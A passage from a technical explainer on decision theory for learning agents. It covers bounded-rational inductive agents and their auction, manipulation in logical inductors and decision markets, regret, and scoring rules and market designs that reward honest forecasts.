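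These two properties of the allowance yield the two conditions. When the agent overestimates, the winning hypothesis pays more than it receives and loses the difference from its wealth. No hypothesis can go into debt, because its bid never exceeds its wealth. Total overestimates minus total underestimates therefore can't exceed the total allowance so far. After a million rounds this allowance is at most about 24, so the average overestimate, net of underestimates, is at most about 0.000024.

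To show coverage, suppose a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often. In each of those rounds, its promise is higher than the winning bid, so it must be too poor to bid its full promise, and its wealth is below 1. Its total allowance grows without bound, so it can stay poor only by losing all that money in rounds it wins, and its record therefore goes to minus infinity. It must also win infinitely many rounds, because if it stopped winning, its allowance would eventually let it bid its full promise in every round, and it could no longer outpromise the agent.

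The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis had enough time to run the agent's program, it could repeatedly promise 1 for an option that the agent was about to reject, outpromising the agent each time without ever being tested. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the extra factor must grow without limit but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

### What it costs to keep the agent on the 5

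Suppose a manipulating hypothesis starts with a wealth of 100 and always recommends the 5. Another hypothesis recommends the 10, promises 0.9 and can afford to bid that much. The manipulator has to bid more than 0.9 to win, but receives only 0.5 in return. It loses at least 0.4 each round it wins, so its initial wealth lasts at most 250 such rounds.

| | Conditional market | Auction |
|---|---|---|
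| How the manipulator keeps the agent on the 5 | Sells bets on the 10 | Bids more than 0.9 for the 5 |
| What happens when the agent takes the 5 | The bets are void | It pays its bid and receives 0.5 |
| Its wealth after 250 rounds, starting from 100 | About 100 | About 0 |

The manipulator's allowance pays for a few more attempts. If the manipulator is second on the list, its allowance totals about 3.6 over a million rounds, enough for at most nine rounds at a loss of 0.4 each.

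Oesterheld and colleagues start every hypothesis at zero, so a head start of 100 departs from their construction, but their argument about the limit still appears to hold. The bound on total overestimation rises by 100, which still goes to zero when divided by the number of rounds. To remain poor, the manipulator has to lose its head start as well as its allowances, so its record still goes to minus infinity. The same reasoning holds for any finite total of head starts.

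A cleverer manipulator could do better as long as nobody else bids more than 0.9 for the 10. It could win some rounds by recommending the 10 at a little over 0.9, gaining almost 0.1 each time. About four such rounds would pay for one in which it forced the 5. The agent would then take the 5 in nearly a fifth of all rounds forever, the most the criterion allows when the best reliable promise is 0.9. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the 10 removes this income once it is wealthy enough to bid that much.

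The order of the list still affects how long the agent waits for the better note. If an early hypothesis recommends the 5 and promises exactly 0.5, it breaks even every time it wins and can keep winning until another hypothesis bids more for the 10. With the allowance 1/(n·i²), the third hypothesis on the list takes 51 rounds to accumulate more than 0.5, the fifth about 150,000, and the tenth about 3 × 10^21.

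A more generous allowance shortens the wait, but it also gives bad hypotheses more money to spend. Dividing by the square root of n instead of n still satisfies both requirements on the allowance:

| Allowance in round n | Rounds until the tenth hypothesis has more than 0.5 | Largest possible average overestimate after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n·i²) | About 3 × 10^21 | 0.00002 |
| 1/(√n·i²) | About 660 | 0.003 |

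The designer of an exploring agent faces a similar choice when setting ε. But in the auction, a bad hypothesis loses money each time the agent follows it, so the tests become rarer without the need for a separate exploration rule.

### Sure payoffs and unpredictable ones

The 5-and-10 problem is a special case of a general theorem. Suppose that in every round t some option is sure to pay at least L_t if the agent takes it, and that a fast program can identify the option and calculate L_t. Then a BRIA that covers all fast hypotheses earns at least the average of these guaranteed amounts in the limit. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises L_t. Since this hypothesis always keeps its promise, the agent can reject it only finitely often. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that can decline to take part.

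The guarantee concerns only what happens when the agent takes the option, so it can apply to problems where the payoffs depend on the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking only the opaque box always wins the large prize, so a BRIA learns to take one box.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer is a sharper example. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and therefore both payoffs. If it were going to take the sure option, the other would pay 1, so it should switch. If it were going to take the other option, it would get 0, so it should take the sure 0.5 instead. An agent that chooses optimally therefore cannot know all logical facts.

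A BRIA avoids this difficulty because it only considers the reward an option yields when the agent takes it. For the adversarial option, that reward is always 0. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 1 therefore fails every test, while one that recommends the sure option and promises 0.5 never fails. The BRIA learns to estimate 0.5, and the share of rounds in which it takes the sure option approaches 100%.

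A further theorem covers payoffs that are fixed but too hard to compute. Suppose the agent can either take a known amount x_t or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The standard theory of rational choice recommends calculating the digit, which may be impossible in practice. A BRIA reaches a sensible policy through two kinds of hypothesis:

- A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises x_t always keeps its promise. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least x_t from some round on.
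- A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns 0.5 per test on average, provided that the agent can't predict the digits. Its record grows, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49 from some round on. Other hypotheses promise amounts still closer to 0.5.

In the limit, the estimate must be at least the larger of x_t and 0.5, and the agent must earn that much on average. To do so, it must bet on the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and take the known amount when x_t is above 0.5. If x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, this policy earns an average of 0.6 a round, whereas always betting or always taking the known amount earns 0.5.

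The theorem applies to any payoffs that look random to a program as powerful as the agent, meaning that no such program can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the average payoff differs from the stated mean. A BRIA then earns at least the mean on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for truly random payoffs.

### Two BRIAs in a game

Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player that defects is therefore guaranteed at least 1. (Dividing the payoffs by five puts them between 0 and 1.)

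Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, the usual name for a result that a game has many possible outcomes. For any pattern of play that gives each player more on average than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, there are two BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, each BRIA in any such pair gets on average at least the amount it could guarantee itself that way.

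Mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each agent 3, which is more than 1. In the construction, each agent always estimates that it will get, say, 2. In nearly every round, both agents cooperate and test nothing. In a small fraction of rounds, one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more than 2, and the other agent defects. The tested hypothesis then gets 1 if it recommends defecting and 0 if it recommends cooperating. Both are less than it promised, so the records of all such hypotheses go to minus infinity and the agent may reject them. Neither agent overestimates, because each gets almost 3 a round on average.

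The agent with forced exploration learned to defect because its opponent cooperated on the days it tried defecting. Here the opponent defects in exactly the test rounds. The result depends on this coordination, which the BRIA criterion permits but doesn't require.

The criterion also allows much less attractive patterns. The two agents could defect almost all the time, or one could defect against a cooperating partner in 60% of rounds, with both cooperating in the rest, for average payoffs of 4.2 and 1.2. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how two particular BRIAs will play. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of a BRIA's actions converge to a standard equilibrium.

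A BRIA considers only the current round's reward, so when BRIAs cooperate, they also do so for a different reason than players in repeated games, who cooperate to avoid being punished in later rounds.

### The case against regret

Researchers who study repeated choices with unknown payoffs often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much better the best available option would have done than the one it chose. They require the average regret to go to zero.

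No deterministic agent can avoid regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. If it takes the sure 0.5, the other option would have paid 1, and if it takes the other option, it gets 0 instead of 0.5, so its regret is 0.5 in every round. An agent that randomises can have no expected regret, provided its coin is independent of the payoff rule. If it takes the sure option at random half the time, the other option also pays 0.5 on average.

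Randomising would also ensure that bets in the conditional market keep being settled. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most artificial agents could randomise. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its random-number generator and any unpredictable inputs, such as a video stream. But they object to a theory of rational choice that works only because situations without independent randomness happen to be rare.

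They also argue that regret can be the wrong quantity to minimise. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes option 1 with probability p. The reward for option 1 is 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than that. The expected reward and regret are

reward = 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4,

regret = p²/4.

| Probability p of option 1 | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Expected reward | Expected regret |
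|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret never takes option 1, so it receives the lowest possible reward. A deterministic BRIA takes option 1 because a hypothesis can promise a reward of 0.75 for it and keep that promise in every test.

A defender of causal decision theory could reply that option 2 is the better choice at any given p, just as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer to Newcomb's problem is controversial, so they also consider a version in which both options always pay the same amount, 1/4 + p/2. Every agent then has zero regret, so regret can't distinguish an agent that always takes option 1 and gets 0.75 from one that never does and gets 0.25. The defender's reply doesn't apply to this version,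 because neither option is better at any given p.

### What the guarantees leave out

All the theorems concern averages over unlimited time. Like a logical inductor, a BRIA may behave badly for any finite number of rounds.

The theory also ignores the effect of a choice on later rounds. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 now and reduces every later reward to zero, while another gives 0.5 now and leaves later rewards unchanged. A BRIA can take the first option and still satisfy the criterion, which is easy to meet once no option guarantees a reward above zero.

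Testing a hypothesis means taking the action it recommends, which can be harmful. If the action is worthless and some reliable hypothesis bids 0.9 for a better one, the auction limits the number of tests, because a hypothesis that recommends the worthless action loses at least 0.9 each time it is tested. If these hypotheses have only their allowances to spend, an allowance of 1/(n·i²) pays for at most 26 tests in a million rounds. An agent that explored the action with probability 0.01 would take it about 10,000 times. But if the action is fatal, even one test is too many, and coverage may require infinitely many.

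A BRIA estimates only the reward of the option it takes. Unlike a logical inductor, it has no coherent set of probabilities for statements about the world. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could supply one, and conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to construct BRIAs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an alternative to the auction that keeps explicit probabilities. Its agents are Bayesian and predict their own behaviour along with the environment's. They reason as evidential decision theory recommends, which means returning to conditioning on their own actions.

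### Plans that take several rounds

The auction is hard to extend to long-term plans because a plan may need several actions in a row. If hypotheses bid for each action separately, an outsider can ruin a plan by slightly outbidding its owner for one essential step, and the owner will have paid for earlier steps that are worth little without the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in a footnote that combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid for bundles, could let an agent optimise across decisions.

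A hypothesis could then buy a whole sequence of actions together with the reward that follows. The auction rules would have to specify whether it must sell the remaining actions if another hypothesis later offers more than it paid. If it can refuse, a hypothesis that is rich at the start can buy long sequences cheaply and use the income to keep outbidding newcomers, which brings back the influence of initial wealth.

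Forced sales lead to the "hyena problem". Suppose an action on day 1 is followed by a fair coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3. The reward is 15 after heads and 5 after tails, so the action is worth 10 on average. A hypothesis that knows this can pay up to 10 for the right to the reward. A "hyena" is another hypothesis that waits for the coin toss, then offers 11 after heads, which forces the owner to sell, and nothing after tails.

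| Coin | Reward | First owner receives | Hyena's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Tails | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The first owner can now afford to bid only 8 for the action. If another action has a certain reward of 9, the agent takes that one instead and gets 1 less on average. The hyena contributes nothing to the choice on day 1 but takes part of the reward for it.

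The owner could protect itself by making its bids depend on the coin, so that it values the contract at 15 after heads. But it would then have to track every fact that might change the value of its plan, even when knowing the average was enough to choose well. A separate prediction market could supply these valuations, but it could again misprice untaken actions if its bets depended too closely on which actions the agent took.

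### Older and newer economies of programs

Computer scientists were building economies of bidding programs long before the BRIA criterion, and those economies handled sequences of actions from the start. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, traces them to John Holland's bucket brigade, in which simple rules bid to act and the winners pay the rules that were active one step earlier. If the last action in a chain earns a reward, these payments gradually pass some of it back to the rules whose earlier actions made it possible. Holland's system could create money out of nothing, a flaw that later designs prevented.

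Eric Baum's Hayek machine added strict property rights. The highest bidder buys the right to act from the previous owner and collects any reward plus the next owner's payment. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes prices that come to estimate the future reward from using a program, much as a winning bid serves as a BRIA's estimate. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) applied the machine to Blocks World, a set of simulated block-stacking puzzles. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2001) reported that a later version solved almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved stacks of at most 8.

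These results were hard to reproduce. When Kwee and colleagues rebuilt the system with some changes, it typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks. They also gave it a ready-made set of five rules that could solve the puzzle at any height. Once they let new programs enter, progress became much slower, probably because the new programs always won the auctions. Finding better programs requires testing new ones, but each test interrupts the programs that already work.

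Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no proof that the earlier bidding schemes led to the best overall behaviour. They used Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They proved that if every program bids the true long-run value of its action, none can gain by changing its own bid, and the programs together choose optimally. This result assumes that programs adjust their bids to increase their profits. The BRIA theorems don't need this assumption, because a hypothesis follows a fixed rule and runs out of money if the rule is bad.

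Chang and colleagues also give each program a copy, so that the second-highest bid equals the highest and the buyer keeps no surplus. This suggests an answer to the hyena problem. If two equally informed hyenas compete after heads, they should bid the price up to 15, and the first owner can again afford to pay 10 for the action. A hyena that knows something no other bidder knows would still profit.

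Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, discuss BRIAs alongside the Hayek machine and describe a "deep market" in which wealth limits each bid, as in the BRIA auction, and the winner pays the previous owner, as in the Hayek machine. They suggest charging the current owner a small rent at each step so that it can't profit by holding out. The rent might also weaken the advantage of a rich first owner. They also propose a "wide market" that divides the state of the world into separate goods, so that a program needs to value only the part it buys.

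*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy of language-model agents that share one model but have different prompts. When a new agent first becomes eligible to act, it gets a fixed bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so it is tested at least once. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero, whereas a BRIA's allowance eventually pays for another test of any hypothesis that still promises more than the BRIA does.

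On a set of mathematics problems, the economy of agents restricted to short outputs improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run and 43.9% on average. A single unrestricted agent using the same model reached 51.9%, which is above the economy's average but below its best run.

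## Incentives of self-interested traders in decision markets

The bidding programs in an auction and the traders in a logical inductor follow fixed rules, but people who trade for profit choose what to report and can foresee how a report will change the decision. In a decision market, this can make manipulation profitable even for a trader who isn't rich and doesn't care which action is taken. The manipulator in the 5-and-10 problem exploits the rule that bets on an untaken action are refunded. A self-interested trader can use the same rule to lie about one action for free, and so bring about another action on which the trader's bets pay better.

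The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. The decision maker opens a conditional market for each available action, uses the final prices to choose one, and voids the bets on the other actions. Hanson didn't analyse the incentives this creates. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) was the first formal analysis of them.

### One expert whose forecast determines the decision

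The simplest case has a single expert and no market. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. For example, a logarithmic rule could pay

1 + log₁₀ p dollars,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule is strictly proper for events that the forecast can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather.

It no longer rewards honesty when the forecast determines the decision. In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The decision maker asks the expert for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher one, and scores only the forecast for that action. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expert's expected payment is

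1 + 0.5 × log₁₀ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₁₀ 0.5 ≈ 0.70.

If the expert reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the decision maker takes the second. The expected payment is then

1 + 0.25 × log₁₀ 0.25 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The expert loses nothing by lying about the first action, because nobody will see how that action would have turned out. The expert profits from the lie because the logarithmic rule pays more for predictable outcomes, and an action that fails three times out of four is easier to predict than a coin toss. The expert gains less than 6 cents, and the lie halves the decision maker's chance of success.

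Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the decision rule is deterministic. Take two beliefs that lead to the same action and differ only about the others. Reporting either one has the same expected payment whichever of the two the expert holds, so each report can't be strictly better than the other for an expert who believes it. (Such a pair always exists. With two actions and three possible forecasts for each, there are nine reports. If no two reports agreed about the action they led to, each action could follow from at most three of them, which accounts for only six.)

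They therefore proposed a weaker condition, called quasi-strict properness. Honesty must be among the best reports, and every best report must be accurate about the action the decision maker takes. When each action can only succeed or fail, the following rule meets this condition. If the expert gives the chosen action a probability p of success, the rule pays 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure. If the true probability is q, the expected payment is

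q × (2p − p²) − (1 − q) × p² = q² − (q − p)².

The first term is larger for actions more likely to succeed, and the second penalises inaccuracy. In the example, an honest expert now expects 0.25, while one who steers the decision maker to the second action expects at most 0.0625.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, described every proper scoring rule for a single expert, for any decision rule and any number of outcomes. For a decision maker who wants the highest expected utility, one such rule pays 2Uu − U², where U is the expected utility the expert reports for the chosen action and u is the utility that results. (This works if utilities are never negative.)

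### Why the rule fails in a market

A decision market usually pays several traders through a market scoring rule. Each trader in turn may replace the current forecast and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. A trader who makes the forecast worse owes money. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the decision maker pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last.

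With Othman and Sandholm's rule, a trader who changes the forecast for the chosen action from p_old to p_new has an expected payment of

(q − p_old)² − (q − p_new)².

The trader's payment lacks the q² term that gave the single expert a reason to prefer the better action. The trader instead wants the decision maker to take the action whose old forecast was furthest from the truth.

Chen and Kash retell an example in which the market gives action A a 0.8 chance of success and action B a 0.3 chance. The last trader knows that the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If the trader corrects the forecast for B to 0.75, the decision maker takes A, the bet on B is void, and the trader gets nothing. If the trader instead reports 0.81 for B, the decision maker takes B, and the trader's expected gain is 0.45² − 0.06², or about 20 cents. (Chen and Kash say about 15 cents, but the formula gives 20.) The trader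 can lose at most 57 cents.

The chosen action can be much worse than the rejected one. If B's true chance were 0.6, reporting 0.81 would still earn the trader almost 5 cents on average, while the decision maker would get a quarter fewer successes than with the rejected action.

Othman and Sandholm showed that when a market takes the action with the highest forecast, every scoring rule leaves traders some opportunities to profit by exaggerating. If action B is only slightly worse than action A, a tiny exaggeration of B's forecast is enough to change the decision to B. The exaggeration costs the trader very little and earns almost the full reward for correcting B's price. An honest trader would not receive that reward, because the market would take A. Othman and Sandholm suggested choosing a scoring rule that keeps the incentive to exaggerate small.

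A trader can also profit by understating the value of the better action, as the manipulator does in the 5-and-10 problem. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. An honest report would lead the company to choose wind and earn the trader nothing. If the trader instead lowers the solar forecast to 1/3 and the wind forecast to zero, the company chooses solar. Under a standard quadratic scoring rule, the trader then expects to gain 2/9.

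Later traders may not correct a false forecast. Once the market has reached 0.8 for A and 0.81 for B, a trader who knows the true chances can restore B's forecast to 0.75, but the decision maker then takes A and the trader earns nothing. Chen and Kash note that the market can get stuck at the wrong forecast. A trader with different beliefs might still move it. A trader who is sure that the final forecast will be correct, whatever anyone reports now, has no reason to lie. Traders near the close would find this confidence hard to justify, since the last trader can profit from a false report.

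One remedy is to pay a trader the whole score for a forecast instead of the difference from the previous score. This restores the q² and makes honesty optimal for someone who expects to trade last, but it is expensive. If B opens at 0.5, the market scoring rule can cost the decision maker at most 25 cents on B, however many people trade, whereas paying whole scores can cost up to a dollar per trader. Chen and Kash therefore suggest offering whole scores only occasionally, to a trader picked at random.

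### Giving every action a chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues showed how the market itself can reward honesty. They proved that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if its decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability whatever the final forecast.

Full support is necessary for much the same reason that deterministic rules fail. If the final forecast gives an action no chance, nobody will test what traders report about it, so those reports can't affect their expected payments. To show that full support is sufficient, Chen and colleagues divide each payment by the probability d of the action taken:

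payment = (score of new forecast − score of old forecast) / d.

If the decision maker takes an action that had probability d, the market pays the trader 1/d times the improvement in the score. Each action therefore adds d × (1/d) = 1 times the expected improvement to the trader's expected payment. The total is the same as in separate prediction markets, one for each action, that all settle.

In the example with A and B, an honest trader now expects to earn 0.45², or 0.2025, for correcting B, whichever action the decision maker is likely to take. A trader who reports 0.81 expects to earn only 0.1989, so influencing the decision no longer helps.

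Randomising without this weighting would barely reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, but doesn't divide the payments by the probability of the action taken. The honest trader's correction counts in 1% of cases, for an expected payment of 0.002, while the exaggerated report counts in 99% of cases, for an expected payment of 0.197, almost a hundred times as much.

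The wrong payments can even make traders replace a correct forecast with a false one. Chen and Kash consider a decision maker who takes each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success, and a scoring rule that is strictly proper for a single expert. Each trader is paid the difference between their own score and the previous trader's. If the market correctly gives the actions chances of 0.8 and 0.7, the next trader does best to report 0.75 for both. This makes the decision maker take the worse action slightly more often, which lowers the trader's own expected score by half a cent but the previous trader's by a whole cent, so the false report earns half a cent. It also removes all the information about which action is better, and no later trader gains by restoring it.

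Chen and colleagues' 2014 article compares the correct weighting to marking exams. A teaching assistant who has time to mark only one answer per student can pick a question at random and divide its mark by the probability of picking it. Each student's expected total is then the same as if the assistant had marked every answer, so students have no reason to neglect the questions that the assistant is less likely to pick. Traders, like students, don't need to know the exact probabilities. They only need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the decision maker will apply the weighting.

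With a single expert, a decision rule can give an action zero probability for some forecasts and still be part of a strictly proper scheme. But these forecasts are exceptions, since there are forecasts arbitrarily close to each of them for which the rule gives every action a positive probability.

Strict properness ensures only that honesty maximises the expected payment for the current report. A trader who reports more than once might still mislead the others and profit later by correcting their mistakes. If each trader's information about one action is independent of the other actions, existing results for prediction markets imply that the forecast eventually reflects what all the traders know. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when information about one action also bears on another.

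### What a small probability costs

The decision maker wants to take the apparently worse action as rarely as possible. But if it takes that action with a probability of 1%, the market must multiply the payments for that action by 100. The table shows the effect on the honest trader who corrects B's forecast from 0.3 to 0.75.

| Probability of taking B | Payment if B succeeds | Payment if B fails | Expected payment | Standard deviation |
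|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.43 | −$0.47 | $0.20 | $0.39 |
| 0.1 | $4.28 | −$4.73 | $0.20 | $1.37 |
| 0.01 | $42.75 | −$47.25 | $0.20 | $4.39 |
| 0.001 | $427.50 | −$472.50 | $0.20 | $13.89 |

In the third row, the trader gets nothing 99% of the time and otherwise wins or loses more than $40. The theorem assumes that traders care only about their average payment. A cautious trader might not risk $47.25 for an expected gain of 20 cents, and the decision maker would then not get that trader's information.

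The decision maker also takes on more risk, since it pays the traders' winnings. Chen and colleagues show that if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero, the decision maker's possible loss has no limit. They therefore propose setting a budget first. For each action, the decision maker divides the largest unweighted payment it might owe by the budget to get the lowest affordable probability. Any probability left over goes to the preferred action. In the example, a budget of $42.75 allows a probability of 1% for B, and $4.28 allows about 10%.

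Even a decision maker who can afford the payments may not keep the promise to randomise. To reward honest forecasts about two software developers, a manager would occasionally have to hire the one forecast to be slower. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and think practical decision markets will probably need a more believable design.

Randomised decision markets resemble ε-exploration. Both require the decision maker to take a seemingly worse action with a small probability, so that bets on it sometimes settle, and both are unsuitable if that action could be disastrous. Making this probability smaller lets the manipulator of a logical inductor keep control for longer. But in a weighted decision market, it makes the payments riskier and does not change the expected loss from a false report in any single decision.

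The inductor's traders don't need the weighting, because they don't choose their reports to influence the agent. The weighting also wouldn't make the manipulator lose its wealth any faster. A trader with limited wealth must be able to cover its worst possible loss, so if bets on the 10 paid a hundred times as much, the trader could place only a hundredth as many. The agent would still have to take the 10 three times before the manipulator in the toy market lost control.

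The source of randomness can also differ. An inductor-based agent has to explore at times that its own market can't predict, whereas the organiser of a human decision market can roll a die after trading closes. Traders may know the odds in advance, provided the result is still unknown when they trade.

### Paying for a recommendation

A decision maker who doesn't want to randomise can stop asking about actions that nobody will take. In the 2014 article, Chen and colleagues propose asking one expert to recommend an action and paying the expert according to the result. For example, the energy company could offer to pay the expert $1,000 if its investment makes a profit. An expert who gives wind a 2/5 chance of making a profit and solar a 1/3 chance expects $400 from recommending wind and $333 from recommending solar. The expert therefore recommends wind, and the company can follow the advice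 every time.

This works for any decision maker who wants the highest expected value. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment rule exists exactly when a convex function that meets a mild smoothness condition can represent the decision maker's preferences over the probabilities of different outcomes. Convexity implies that tossing a coin between two actions is never strictly better than both of them. No suitable rule therefore exists for an employer who, for the sake of fairness, prefers tossing a coin between two equally good candidates to picking either one. If the function is strictly convex, the payment rule can also give the expert an incentive to forecast the recommended action's result accurately.

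The method assumes a single expert who has no other interest in the decision and cares only about the average payment. Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine conflicting recommendations from several experts and how to share the credit among them. The BRIA auction resolves such conflicts by making programs bid for the right to choose, but it needs many rounds to identify which programs keep their promises.

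### Two experts in direct competition

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) instead makes experts compete. In the simplest version, two experts forecast the result of every action, and each receives their own score minus the other's, so the game is zero-sum. The decision maker can then take the preferred action without randomising.

The logarithmic example shows why this removes the incentive to steer the decision. Both experts know that the actions have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Without a competitor, an expert could raise the expected payment from 0.70 to 0.756 by bringing about the second action, which is more predictable. If one of two competing experts does this, the honest rival's expected score is also 0.756, so the expected difference between their scores is zero. Since the scoring rule is strictly proper for any given action, an expert cannot expect to beat an honest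 rival with the same beliefs, whichever action the decision maker takes.

The experts also can't profitably settle on a shared lie if the decision maker takes the action with the highest single forecast. Suppose both report 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. One of them could instead report the truth for the first action, 0.5. The decision maker would then take that action, and the honest expert would expect to beat the other by about 0.10.

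This argument assumes that both experts have the same beliefs and don't agree to share their winnings. If one of them knows more about a particular action, there is again an incentive to manipulate the decision. Suppose both know that A has a 0.8 chance of success, but only the first expert knows that B's chance is 0.75, while the second reports 0.3. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the first expert can report 0.81 for B and expect to win about 20 cents, like the trader in the market, with the second expert's forecast taking the place of the previous trader's. Joint scoring therefore suits experts who know the same things, which limits its use in markets, since they are meant to combine the knowledge of people who know different things.

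### Shares that pay more when an action is unlikely

Scoring rules are unfamiliar to most traders and leave people owing money after the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) replaces them with shares that traders pay for in advance. A share in one outcome of an action pays 1/φ dollars if the decision maker takes the action and that outcome occurs, where φ is the probability that the action is taken. Otherwise the share pays nothing, and traders get no refund if the action isn't taken.

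The expected profit from moving the prices is the same as under the corresponding weighted scoring rule, so honesty is still optimal. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that, if each share's payout depends only on the action taken, 1/φ is the only payout that ensures this for every trade. But the shares distribute the risk differently. In their example, two actions each have two possible outcomes, and all prices start at 0.5. A trader buys two shares in the first outcome of action 1, which raises its price to 0.88, and one share in the second outcome of action 2, which raises its price to 0.73. The shares cost about $2.05 in total. The table compares the largest possible losses under the two systems.

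| Probability of taking action 1 | Trader's largest loss, scoring rule | Trader's largest loss, shares | Organiser's largest loss, scoring rule | Organiser's largest loss, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.87 | $2.05 | $1.13 | $1.95 |
| 0.1 | $14.34 | $2.05 | $5.66 | $17.95 |
| 0.01 | $143.38 | $2.05 | $56.62 | $197.95 |

Whatever the decision rule, the trader cannot lose more than the purchase price. The organiser bears the risk instead, and its possible loss cannot be bounded in advance, because traders can buy any number of shares in an action that later turns out to be unlikely.

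Wang and Pfeiffer suggest passing this risk on to insurers. A set of one share in every outcome of an action costs $1, and buying it doesn't change any prices. The set pays $1/φ if the decision maker takes the action, which happens with probability φ, so it is a fair lottery ticket. Insurers would sell enough of these sets to reduce the organiser's largest loss to its level under the scoring rule. The insurers would then have to pay if an unlikely action came up. Alternatively, traders could express their forecasts only by selling shares to the organiser. This would limit the organiser's loss to an amount known in advance, but the traders could owe large sums.

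Without refunds, a manipulator who held down the price of the 10 would lose the cost of its shares every time the decision maker took the 5. But traders who bet correctly on the 10 would lose their stakes on those days too. Neither side would gain on the other until the decision maker took the 10, so the decision rule must still take it sometimes.

### Forecasting something other than the outcome

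A decision maker could also avoid randomising by paying traders for forecasts of something that doesn't depend on the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) uses the decision maker's private signal about one of the actions, such as an early test result. Traders have signals of their own, and they forecast the decision maker's signal. After trading ends, the decision maker scores the forecasts against this signal and takes the action that looks best.

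The traders' payments don't depend on the action, so they have no reason to influence it. Their forecasts are still useful because the signals are correlated. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal is good with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. If an action starts with an even chance of success, a trader who gets a good signal should raise that chance to 2/3. The chance that the decision maker's signal about the same action is also good is

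2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

The trader therefore reports 5/9, from which a decision maker who knows how reliable the signals are can work out the 2/3.

The weaker correlation reduces the reward for accuracy. Under a quadratic rule, the expected reward for improving a forecast is proportional to the square of the change, so moving a forecast from 1/2 to 5/9 earns only a ninth of what moving it from 1/2 to 2/3 would. The decision maker could make up for this by paying nine times as much, which is far less than the factor of 100 for an action taken 1% of the time.

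The method requires each signal to be independent of the others once the true quality of the action is fixed. Traders must also trust the decision maker to reveal the signal honestly. Wang and Pfeiffer describe two versions for a decision maker who has no signal:

- The decision maker gives one person a share of the eventual reward in return for revealing their signal, and the others forecast it. The adviser must not trade or collude with the traders.
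- Two people report their signals and receive payments when their reports agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly across a series of similar tasks. The others forecast one of the two signals. The decision maker doesn't have to wait for the outcome of the action before paying, but must prevent collusion between the two, and between them and the traders.

### Simulations with learning agents

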